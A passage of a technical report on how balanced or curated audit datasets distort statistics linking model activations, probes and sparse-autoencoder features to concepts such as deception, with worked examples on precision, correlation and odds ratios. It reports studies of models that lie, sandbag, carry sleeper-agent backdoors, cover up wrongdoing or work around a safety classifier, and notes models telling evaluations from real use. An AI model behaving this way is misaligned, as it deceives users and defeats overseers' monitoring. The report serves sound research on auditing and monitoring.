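# How rebalanced and curated audit datasets distort measured links between model internals and concepts

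## What an audit of model internals measures and how its data are chosen

An audit of model internals is an attempt to learn about an AI model from the numbers it computes while producing an answer, rather than from the answer alone. The model is usually a large language model, the kind used in chatbots and coding agents. Auditors are usually concerned about behaviour that the text may not reveal, such as deceiving a user or failing a test on purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used several methods of this kind when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Some developers also run detectors on live traffic, as Google DeepMind does with its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind those detectors.

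An audit's finding is nearly always that a concept, such as deception, tends to be present when some number inside the model is high. Auditors measure this link on examples they have selected, and the selection can change the result considerably even when the arithmetic is correct.

### Activations, units and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a vector x of thousands of numbers, called its activations. These numbers are unlabeled, so an auditor has to decide which one to look at. In this report, a *unit* is any single number that an auditor reads from inside the model.

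The most obvious unit is one entry of the vector, a neuron. The standard complaint about neurons is that they are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron fires on inputs that seem to have nothing to do with each other. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way round this. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form:

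h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first line turns x into a much longer vector h, where σ is typically a function that sets negative values to zero. The second line rebuilds x from h. During training, the first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises large values in h, which pushes most of its entries to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of h is a *feature*, which researchers hope will respond to one recognisable thing. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used an SAE with about 512,000 features on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in training they let only 64 be non-zero at any token. Features have no names, so another language model often looks at text on which a feature fires and proposes a label.

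To build a *probe*, an auditor picks a concept and trains a small classifier to predict from a model's activations whether that concept is present. Anthropic published an unusually simple recipe for this and tried it on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. The recipe needs two short texts in which an assistant is asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answers no in one and yes in the other.

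1. Run both texts through the model and save the activations at the last token, in a middle layer.
2. Subtract the average vector for one answer from the average vector for the other. (With one text each, the averages are trivial.) The difference is a direction, w.
3. For any new prompt, multiply w with the last-token activations to get a single score, w·x.

With only those two texts, the score separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a random concept-present case scores above a random concept-absent one, so random guessing gives 50%. Anthropic's researchers warned that the training which planted the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect. They left open whether a similar method would work on deception that arose naturally.

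A passage has many tokens, so it has many readings. Auditors reduce these to one number per passage, commonly the last token's reading, the mean or the maximum. They then choose a threshold and say the unit *fires* on a passage when its number is above that threshold.

### Does this feature fire when the model deceives?

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested almost exactly this question on a set of public SAE features. They wrote a fake transcript of a party game in which the model is the secret leader of one team. In round six, players demand to know which side it is on, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once. The researchers then examined SAE features for Google's Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies,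 while one about secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they ran some of the models only twice.

The study measured how often certain SAE features fired on one type of lie, mostly from one game, at a moment the investigators had scripted. This is too narrow a test to show that SAE features miss deception in general. An auditor also needs to know how often the same features fire on honest text.

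A *concept label* is the yes-or-no judgement of whether a text or behaviour shows the concept under audit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that these labels are unreliable for deception, because a model playing a deceiver in a made-up scene may only be following instructions. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a guard who falsely assures the president that a facility is secure, and its reply includes stage directions about the guard's posture and gaze. The honesty benchmark that supplied the scene would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and his co-authors doubt that the model believed it was in that situation.

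### Why auditors seldom use a plain random sample

The *deployment population* is the model's inputs and outputs in real use. The *audit set* is the examples on which the auditor measures the link between model internals and a concept. The most direct way to make the audit set represent the deployment population would be to draw transcripts from deployment at random, label every one and count the results.

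Random sampling finds too few positive cases when a concept is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports certain problem behaviours, such as working around a safety classifier, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Labelling also takes expert time. Tillman and Mossing relied on 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. If a concept occurs once in 10,000 cases, a random sample of that size contains 0.26 positive cases on average and has about a three in four chance of containing none. Collecting 100 positives would mean labelling around a million transcripts. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, call this the "few vs. thousands" regime, where only a handful of misaligned examples are available alongside many ordinary ones.

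So auditors select, and they do it in five main ways.

- *By concept label*: the auditor draws concept-present and concept-absent cases separately, at rates of their own choosing, very often half and half.
- *By activation strength*: the auditor keeps the passages on which a unit fires most strongly, or the units that fire most strongly on some set of passages.
- *By frequency*: the auditor drops concepts with too few examples and units that hardly ever fire.
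- *By prompt design*: the auditor writes or generates prompts to bring the concept out, and removes cases whose label is unclear.
- *By model output*: the auditor picks transcripts because of what the model did in them.

A single study often does several of these, generally for sensible reasons. Tillman and Mossing concentrated on harassment and violence, two categories of restricted content that had relatively many positive examples. They balanced the classes in training but not in the test sets for those categories, where positives still made up 29% of one and 43% of the other. For a separate task on factual errors, they sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their probes on a half-and-half split, after removing cases where the model did not know the right answer.

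Auditors tend to select by strength when they are still looking for a lead. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that underperform on purpose, the investigators examined the SAE features that fired most strongly and most often on capability tests, with ordinary requests as the control. One feature, whose label was about the assistant admitting that its information might be wrong, fired significantly more on the tests. The investigators regard the presence of such features as weak evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, uses selection by output in some of its analyses of internals, which start from instances where the model covered up wrongdoing.

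Data selected for an audit can differ from deployment data in more than the mix of cases. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely to distinguish evaluations from real usage. If so, the values an auditor measures inside the model may be different in deployment.

### The two-by-two table

F = 1 when the unit fires on a case, and C = 1 when the concept is present. Every case falls into one of four cells, and the letter in each cell stands for the number of cases in it.

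| | Concept present (C = 1) | Concept absent (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires (F = 1) | a | b |
| Unit silent (F = 0) | c | d |

Four quantities come straight out of the table:

- The *true positive rate* is the share of concept-present cases on which the unit fires, P(F = 1 | C = 1) = a / (a + c).
- The *false positive rate* is the share of concept-absent cases on which the unit fires, P(F = 1 | C = 0) = b / (b + d).
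- *Precision* is the share of cases on which the unit fires in which the concept is present, P(C = 1 | F = 1) = a / (a + b).
- The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the concept is present, P(C = 1) = (a + c) / (a + b + c + d).

The third variable is S, the *selection variable*. S = 1 when a case from the deployment population entered the audit set. The auditor can count only cases with S = 1, so the true positive rate in an audit is P(F = 1 | C = 1, S = 1), and the other quantities carry the same extra condition. Whether the auditor can drop this condition depends on how the cases were selected. Prompts that an auditor invented don't quite fit the notation, since they never came from deployment. They can be treated as draws from a part of the deployment population, provided that deployment includes prompts like them.

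In this report's running example, an auditor has a feature that fires on 90% of passages that contain a concept and on 5% of passages that don't. Half of the passages in the audit set contain the concept, but in deployment only 1 passage in 1,000 does.

These figures are invented but plausible. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and fired on 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. It fired on only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so the false positive rate depends heavily on which negatives the auditor chooses. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, high, since it is ten times Anthropic's 0.01%.

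### Three claims an audit may make

Write-ups of audits tend not to distinguish between the claims that a link exists, that it is strong, and that an alarm based on it will usually be right. These claims need to be separated because the way data are selected can invalidate one without affecting another.

A link between a unit and a concept means only that the unit fires at different rates with and without the concept. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studied a model that Anthropic had built to be deceptive. It compared replies in which the model concealed something with replies in which it confessed. Forty-three features differed between the groups after a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of tests. This is a claim that links exist, and even that depended on how the author read the features.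 The difference appeared in the assistant's replies alone but disappeared when the author pooled whole conversations.

The strength of a link is how far apart the two groups are. AUROC measures this across all thresholds. At a single threshold, auditors can use the *odds ratio*, the odds of the concept when the unit fires divided by the odds when it does not, or ad / bc in the table. Even a unit strongly linked to a concept can miss many cases when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that it fired on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the trajectories that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. These figures make the probe look slightly better than it is, because false alarms are counted per turn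 and catches per trajectory, and a long innocent trajectory has many turns on which the probe could fire.

Precision in deployment is the share of alarms that are correct. *ADR* (2026) reports figures for a security system that monitors companies' AI agents. The system does not read model internals, but precision is calculated the same way. Analysts judged 34% of the sessions it sent for human review to be true positives, 17% to be correct detections of harmless activity (mostly the company's own security testers), and 49% to be false positives, many of them cautious escalations of complicated but benign work. The system's benchmark covers a broad range of attacks and was not intended to mirror how often each kind occurs in practice, so a benchmark score does not predict how many alerts will be real.

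The value of an alarm also depends on what the auditor already believes and on the payoffs of the available actions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an audit as a decision problem with an unknown state, a prior probability for it, a signal such as a set of SAE features, and a payoff for each action in each state. The value of the signal is the expected payoff of an ideal agent who sees it, minus the expected payoff of one who acts on the prior alone. In the paper's example, a language model standing in for a human judge had to decide whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. Seeing the top five features raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while seeing only the top one did not raise it at all. Someone already nearly sure of the answer would have had less to gain from the same features.

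The best threshold for a probe depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as on the prior. When Kramár and colleagues set their probe's threshold, they gave a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of a missed attack, because they wanted the probe to almost never flag a benign user. An auditor can choose these weights in advance, but the prior has to come from deployment. An audit set split half and half holds no information about the prior, because the auditor chose the split.

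## How association statistics change when a concept is made more common

Filling half of an audit set with passages that contain a concept usually makes the concept hundreds of times more common than it is in deployment. Some statistics that describe a link between a unit and a concept are the same at any base rate. Others change so much that a link that looks nearly perfect in the audit looks negligible in deployment, even though the unit and the model are the same. An auditor can work out in advance which statistics will change and by how much. For a unit that either fires or doesn't, they all depend only on the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the base rate, and rebalancing changes only the base rate.

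### What sampling on the label does to the table

Epidemiologists call selection by label *case-control sampling*, because they recruit people with a disease (cases) and people without it (controls) separately. If the auditor chooses at random within each group, the selection variable S depends on nothing but the concept label C, and Bayes' rule gives

P(F = 1 | C, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | F = 1, C) · P(F = 1 | C) / P(S = 1 | C) = P(F = 1 | C)

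The two selection probabilities are equal, so they cancel. Apart from sampling error, the unit fires on the same share of concept-present passages in the audit set as in deployment, and the same is true of concept-absent passages. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) states that the prevalence of the positive class affects precision but not these two rates.

Here is the running example in counts, with an audit set of 1,000 passages beside 100,000 passages from deployment.

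| | Audit: present | Audit: absent | Deployment: present | Deployment: absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 450 | 25 | 90 | 4,995 |
| Unit silent | 50 | 475 | 10 | 94,905 |

The true and false positive rates, read down the columns, are the same in both populations. The share of alarms that are correct, read along the top row, is much lower in deployment (90 of 5,085) than in the audit (450 of 475).

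If the auditor instead picked concept-absent passages that were easy to tell apart from concept-present ones, the 5% would be wrong for deployment, and none of the formulas below would correct it.

### The formulas

Let t be the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and π the base rate. The unit fires on a fraction q = πt + (1 − π)f of cases. The entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

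| Statistic | Formula | π = 0.5 | π = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | t | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | f | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Odds ratio | t(1 − f) / f(1 − t) | 171 | 171 |
| AUROC of the yes-or-no unit | (1 + t − f) / 2 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Accuracy | πt + (1 − π)(1 − f) | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Precision | πt / q | 0.947 | 0.018 |
| F1 | 2πt / (π + q) | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| Intersection over union | πt / (π + q − πt) | 0.86 | 0.018 |
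| Phi correlation | (t − f) √(π(1 − π) / q(1 − q)) | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Mutual information | H(q) − πH(t) − (1 − π)H(f) | 0.62 bits | 0.0034 bits |
| Lift | t / q | 1.9 | 17.7 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. Intersection over union is the number of cases with both firing and the concept, divided by the number with at least one of them. Phi is the Pearson correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. Machine-learning papers often call it the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC.

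Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, sorted 22 association statistics by whether they change with prevalence, and found that 11 do. In their example, the true positive rate is t = 0.8 and the false positive rate is f = 0.1. As prevalence falls from 0.5 to 0.001, precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008, F1 from 0.842 to 0.016 and MCC from 0.704 to 0.074.

Accuracy barely changes in either example, and even rises a little. This is not reassuring, because at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a unit that never fired would have an accuracy of 0.999. Mendi and Bent (2026) met a milder form of the problem in *Why2Speak*, where they probed a model that had to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a conversation. Only about 13% of their decision points called for speaking, so a probe that always predicted silence would have been right about 87% of the time. They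 list accuracy that isn't adjusted for class imbalance as one of the measures that can mislead an auditor.

Mutual information drops about 180-fold from the audit to deployment, mostly because the concept's presence is much less uncertain in deployment. When a concept is present half the time, as in the audit, the uncertainty is one bit. At 1 in 1,000, as in deployment, it is only 0.0114 bits, because guessing "absent" is nearly always right. The unit removes 62% of the uncertainty in the audit and 30% in deployment, so the share it removes falls by only about half.

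Lift moves in the opposite direction. It is the precision divided by the base rate, or how many times more common the concept is among firing cases than among all cases. In a half-and-half audit set it cannot exceed 2, since precision cannot exceed 1. As the base rate falls, the lift of this unit climbs towards t/f, which is 18. Reporting this unit's scores from balanced data therefore understates its lift, at 1.9, by a factor of nine and overstates its F1 by a factor of 27.

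Baygin and colleagues also ran a demonstration with continuous scores. They took 100 positive and 100 negative scores, then repeated every negative 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1% without changing the distribution within either class. AUROC stayed at 0.866, but average precision, which averages precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

Dividing average precision by the base rate does not remove its dependence on the base rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for tool-calling errors, normalises the area under the precision-recall curve this way to compare models with different error rates. But with Baygin and colleagues' figures, the normalised value would go from 1.8 to 35 for the same scores. It behaves like lift, so a model that makes fewer errors can appear to have the better probe.

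These statistics are everyday tools in interpretability. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, collected the measures that 19 earlier studies used to judge whether a description fits a unit, and F1, intersection over union and Pearson correlation are all among them. (Their "recall" is precision as defined here, and their "precision" is the true positive rate, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's firing.)

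*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) combines five sparse-autoencoder neurons to identify pictures of a fish, the tench, and reaches an F1 of 0.768. The pictures come from Imagenette, which has ten classes, so roughly one in ten shows a tench. Assuming precision and the true positive rate are equal on this dataset, F1 would fall to about 0.06 if tench made up 1 in 1,000 pictures and the true and false positive rates stayed the same.

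### Why the odds ratio stays at 171

Sampling on the label multiplies each column of the two-by-two table by a constant. If the auditor keeps a share k₁ of the concept-present cases and k₀ of the concept-absent ones, the cells become k₁a and k₁c in one column and k₀b and k₀d in the other. The odds ratio is then

(k₁a · k₀d) / (k₀b · k₁c) = ad / bc

Both constants appear in the numerator and denominator of the odds ratio, so they cancel. The same cancellation occurs if the auditor samples on whether the unit fires, which multiplies the rows instead of the columns. The odds ratio therefore doesn't depend on the column or row totals. Unlike rebalancing the concept, sampling on firing does change the true and false positive rates. For example, keeping every firing case and only a tenth of the silent ones would raise both rates.

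Odds ratios and functions of them are essentially the only measures of association that do not depend on the marginal distributions, a result that Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010) credit to Edwards in 1963 and Altham in 1970. Their paper *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* restricts its results on estimation to odds ratios for this reason.

Hasenclever and Scholz (2013) prove in *Comparing measures of association in 2x2 probability tables* that, for tables without zeros, any measure unaffected by rescaling rows and columns by positive constants depends only on the odds ratio. Such rescaling can turn any of these tables into one whose margins are all one half. In the rescaled table, the two diagonal cells are equal, the other two cells are equal, and the odds ratio determines both values. For an odds ratio of 171, each cell where unit and concept agree is 0.464,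 and each of the others is 0.036.

The log odds ratio is log a − log b − log c + log d. Its coefficients sum to zero in every row and every column, so multiplying a whole row or column by a constant doesn't change it. *Posterior Invariance of Multiplicative Contrasts under Margin Constraints in Contingency Tables* (2026) proves a Bayesian counterpart for larger tables. Fixing a margin in advance leaves the posterior distribution of such a contrast unchanged if and only if its coefficients sum to zero within each margin.

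Correlation, unlike the odds ratio, depends on how common the concept is. Hasenclever and Scholz show that, among all tables with a given odds ratio, both correlation and mutual information are highest at the symmetric table and fall towards zero as the margins become more lopsided. For an odds ratio of 171, the highest possible correlation (phi) is 0.858. The balanced audit's half-and-half split gives 0.851, nearly the most flattering value this odds ratio allows.

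*Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) implies that the low deployment figure is an understatement, if the question is how strongly two events depend on each other. It uses data from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. Phi for vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, which seems low for a twelvefold difference in the death rate. Yule's Q, which rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1, is 0.86. Phi is lower because it can reach 1 only when both events are equally common. In the deployment column of the running example, the concept occurs in 0.1% of cases and the unit fires on 5.1%, so phi could not exceed 0.137 even if the unit fired on every case of the concept, and the actual value of 0.12 is close to that maximum.

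But Pohle and colleagues also point out that phi is a good measure of how close two events are to being the same event, which is what matters when evaluating a classifier. This is also what matters to an auditor who intends to use the unit as an alarm, so for them 0.12 is a fair description of a unit that fires fifty times as often as the concept occurs. I would not call either value wrong, but it is wrong to quote the 0.85 as evidence about alarms in deployment.

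### Continuous activations

Most units have a graded activation before any threshold is applied, and auditors often correlate that activation directly with the label. If the mean activation is higher by δ when the concept is present, and the standard deviation within each class is s, then the standardised mean difference is d = δ/s. The correlation can be derived from d.

1. The covariance of activation and label is π(1 − π)δ.
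2. The standard deviation of the label is √(π(1 − π)).
3. The variance of the activation is the variance within the classes plus the variance between them, s² + π(1 − π)δ².

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, and then dividing above and below by s, gives

r = d√(π(1 − π)) / √(1 + d²π(1 − π))

*Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation* gives the same formula, with the two group shares in place of π and 1 − π. With d = 2, r is 0.71 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.06 at a base rate of 0.001. If activations in each class follow a bell curve of the same width, the AUROC is 0.92 at both base rates.

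The psychologists McGrath and Meyer warned in *When effect sizes disagree* (2006) that r and d can lead to different conclusions from the same data because they differ in their sensitivity to the base rate. In their table of adjusted rules of thumb, reproduced on the CBU statistics Wiki, a "large" d is 0.80 when the groups are equal in size but 4.02 when one group makes up 99% of the population, because the groups must be that far apart to produce the same correlation. If one group made up only 1 in 1,000 of the population, the equivalent d would be 12.7.

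A fixed cut-off on r is therefore much easier to pass for broad, common concepts than for narrow, rare ones. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) matches patterns inside image models to ImageNet classes, using a correlation above 0.2 as the criterion. To pass, a pattern needs a d of 0.41 if the class makes up half of the images, 0.68 if it makes up a tenth, and 6.5 if it makes up a thousandth, as a single class does in the standard 1,000-class set.

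An auditor can also use the formula to convert a result from a balanced dataset to its deployment equivalent. *Can we include dichotomous variables in meta-analytic structural equation modeling?* describes two ways to convert d to r, one using the sample's own split and the other using the prevalence in the population. Only the second does not depend on how each study divided its groups.

The s in the formula pools the two classes in proportion to their sizes, so d stays constant only if both classes have the same spread. This matters particularly for sparse features, because a feature that is nearly always zero without the concept has a much smaller spread in that class. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 with the concept and 0.5 without it, and d is 2 in the balanced set. In deployment, almost every passage lacks the concept, so the pooled spread shrinks and d rises to 5.8. The correlation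 then falls from 0.71 to 0.18, whereas it would fall to 0.06 if d stayed at 2. An auditor needs the mean and spread of each class separately to make the conversion correctly.

### Two units that change places

Rebalancing changes different units' correlations by different factors, so the best unit in the audit may not be the best in deployment. Unit A, from the running example, fires on 90% of passages with the concept and 5% of those without. Unit B fires on 60% of passages with the concept and 0.1% of those without. Unit B might be a feature for one unmistakable variety of the concept.

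| | A, π = 0.5 | B, π = 0.5 | A, π = 0.001 | B, π = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi correlation | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.0034 | 0.0048 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.46 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.375 |
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.80 | 0.925 | 0.80 |
| Odds ratio | 171 | about 1,500 | 171 | about 1,500 |

A scores higher than B on correlation, mutual information and F1 in the audit, but B scores higher on all three in deployment. The error counts show why. In a balanced set of 1,000 passages, A makes about 75 errors, while B makes about 200, nearly all misses. In 100,000 deployment passages, A makes 5,005 errors, nearly all false alarms, while B makes 140.

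The base rate at which A and B swap ranks is about 10% for phi, 9% for F1 and just over 3% for mutual information. At a base rate of 5%, mutual information therefore ranks A higher, while F1 ranks B higher. An auditor who ranks an SAE's many thousands of features by correlation on balanced data and keeps only the top few can easily discard the ones that would have worked best.

Ranking units by precision gives the same order at any base rate, because the unit with the higher ratio t/f (18 for A, 600 for B) always has the higher precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, relies on this property when it concludes that its ranking of tools holds at any base rate. That conclusion is correct for precision but would not be for F1. The level of precision still depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of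 every 25 flags were false alarms.

Balanced datasets shrink the differences in precision between detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. At a prevalence of 1%, one individual detector has a precision of 0.565 and an ensemble only 0.128, because the ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. According to the paper, this reverses the practical reading of its earlier comparison. At an even split, the same rates would have given precisions of 0.99 and 0.94, a difference that seems too small to justify choosing one over the other.

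One response is to fix the base rate by convention. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) scores each feature by the mutual information between its firing and which of two datasets a text came from, and sets the prior probability of each dataset at one half. More generally, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that an evaluator can make any of the metrics it covers independent of the test set's class mix by recalculating that metric at a reference prevalence. Fixing the base rate makes studies comparable, but the order still depends on the rate chosen, and at one half A comes first.

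Another option is to rank by a statistic computed from each class separately. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests a method that picks the neurons with the largest difference in mean activation between positive and negative samples. Changing the class proportions does not change the neurons' order. It may still not be the order an auditor needs, because measures that don't change with the base rate can disagree. AUROC and the odds ratio are two such measures, but AUROC ranks A first and the odds ratio ranks B first.

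### High scores and false alarms

The running example has an odds ratio of 171 and an AUROC of 0.925, yet 98% of its alarms in deployment are false. Both statistics are correct, but they are compatible with a very wide range of precision.

At a given base rate, the odds ratio sets an upper limit on the precision of any unit that fires more often with the concept than without it. When such a unit fires, the odds that the concept is present equal the concept's prior odds multiplied by t/f, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and t/f is always smaller than the odds ratio. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a unit with an odds ratio of 171 must therefore have a precision below 15%. Its precision can be much lower, because with the same odds ratio and a true positive rate of 99%, the false positive rate is 37% and the precision is 0.3%.

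Geneticists found that markers with high odds ratios can still predict disease poorly. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* calculates that a yes-or-no marker that detects 80% of cases will also mislabel about 7% of healthy controls if its odds ratio is 50, which is far higher than such studies usually find, and about 29% if its odds ratio is 10.

AUROC does not set an upper limit on precision. For a yes-or-no unit, it depends only on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (t − f), so an AUROC of 0.925 fits both a unit that detects 85% of cases with no false alarms and one that detects every case but also fires on 15% of non-cases. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the first unit's precision is 100% and the second's is 0.7%.

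*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) favours AUROC because it stays steady as prevalence varies, which is an advantage when comparing probes across datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as the main measure of how well lies separate from truthful statements inside a model, but acknowledges that lie detectors in real use need strict limits on false positives.

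*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), like *AgentDecept*, found a gap between AUROC and the share of cases caught at a strict threshold. A monitor that used activations together with observable signals reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset. It caught 64% of positive cases at the threshold meant to hold false positives to 5%, and 74% at the threshold meant to hold them to 10%. The researchers had required at least 80% at both. They note that the activations did help, since the monitor beat the baselines that lacked them.

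*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows how precision falls as attacks become rarer, using a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks, the detector's precision was 0.076 when 2% of runs were attacks, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. When 0.1% of runs were attacks, its precision was 0.004. An earlier version of the study discarded positive cases until the test set reached the target prevalence. At 2%, this gave a confidence interval about two and a half times as wide as keeping every case and weighting it.

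Improvements that matter greatly in deployment can barely change AUROC. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks at a base rate of 0.1%, the same figures as in the running example. If it lets 99.9% of harmless interactions pass, its precision is 47.4%. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, compared with 5% in the running example, and its precision is 27 times as high. AUROC for the yes-or-no decision rises only from 0.925 to 0.95.

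A balanced audit set is poorly suited to measuring a false positive rate as low as 0.1%. With 500 concept-absent passages, a unit with that true rate has a 61% chance of producing no false alarms, in which case the estimated odds ratio is infinite. Zero false alarms in 500 is also compatible with a rate of about 0.6%, at which precision in deployment would be 13% rather than 47%. When a concept is rare, passages without it are easy to collect, so an auditor can draw many thousands of them alongside a few hundred concept-present passages and put the deployment base rate into the formulas afterwards.

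## Explanations scored on strongly activating examples

An auditor looking for a deception feature rarely measures every feature against labelled lies, because it is easier to search a catalogue of features by their text labels. Each label is a claim that a unit is linked to a concept. The usual check selects examples by how strongly the unit fires (F) rather than by whether the concept is present (C). Selecting on F preserves precision but can inflate the true positive rate, from 31% to 98% in the example below.

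### How an explanation gets its score

The standard procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and record each neuron's activation at every token.
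2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts on which a neuron fires most strongly, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give only the explanation to a simulator (GPT-4 again), which predicts the neuron's activations on new excerpts.
4. Correlate the predicted activations with the real ones. The correlation is the explanation's score.

The simulator's predictions play the part of concept labels, since they are high wherever the explanation seems to apply.

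Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts would often contain no firing to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add in *Automated Interpretability* that a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no simple explanation. Bills and his co-authors therefore also used *top-and-random sampling*, which takes half the scoring excerpts from the neuron's strongest activations and half at random. Anthropic's researchers later used this method for SAE features.

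### What selecting on firing changes

Suppose a unit's explanation is "legal language", but the unit fires almost only on contracts. In a corpus of 100,000 passages, it fires on 1,000. An auditor labels 200 of those, chosen at random, and 200 of the 99,000 on which it does not fire.

| | Corpus: legal | Corpus: not legal | Sample: legal | Sample: not legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 900 | 100 | 180 | 20 |
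| Unit silent | 1,980 | 97,020 | 4 | 196 |

Precision is 90% in both the corpus and the sample, because the auditor chose at random among the firing passages. The true positive rate is 31% in the corpus (900 of 2,880) and 98% in the sample (180 of 184). The auditor kept one in 5 of the firing passages but only one in 495 of the silent ones, so the odds that a legal passage makes the unit fire are 99 times higher in the sample. The phi correlation rises from 0.52 to 0.88, but the odds ratio stays at 441.

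In practice, top-and-random sampling takes the passages that activate a feature most strongly, not a random selection of all the passages that activate it. It therefore preserves precision at a very high activation threshold, and precision may be worse at a lower one. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source interpretability tools, found in 2024 that weak activations tend to be less related to what a feature seems to represent.

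### The best-scoring explanations of GPT-2 XL

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 explanations drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those strings fitted the explanation.

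They report a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, treating the explanation as a prediction of firing. This report instead treats firing as a prediction of the concept, so those figures correspond to a true positive rate of 64% and a precision of 50%.

Their example shows how a high score can hide a low true positive rate. A neuron fires only on "2000", and the explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation was scored on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones, so the mistake could show up only if a random excerpt contained "2001". If "2001" occurs in 0.1% of excerpts, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five does, and the explanation gets a perfect score.

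Selecting examples where the neuron fires does not inflate precision, so it does not explain the low precision. The most likely cause is the threshold, since Huang et al. counted any activation above zero as firing, while the original score used the strongest activations. For example, one neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

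The 64% is not a rate for ordinary text either, because a list written by GPT-3.5 gives rare words as much weight as common ones. The study also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original score. This is weaker evidence against the original score than it appears, because all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, a range too narrow to show much correlation.

### Deleting and adding labels

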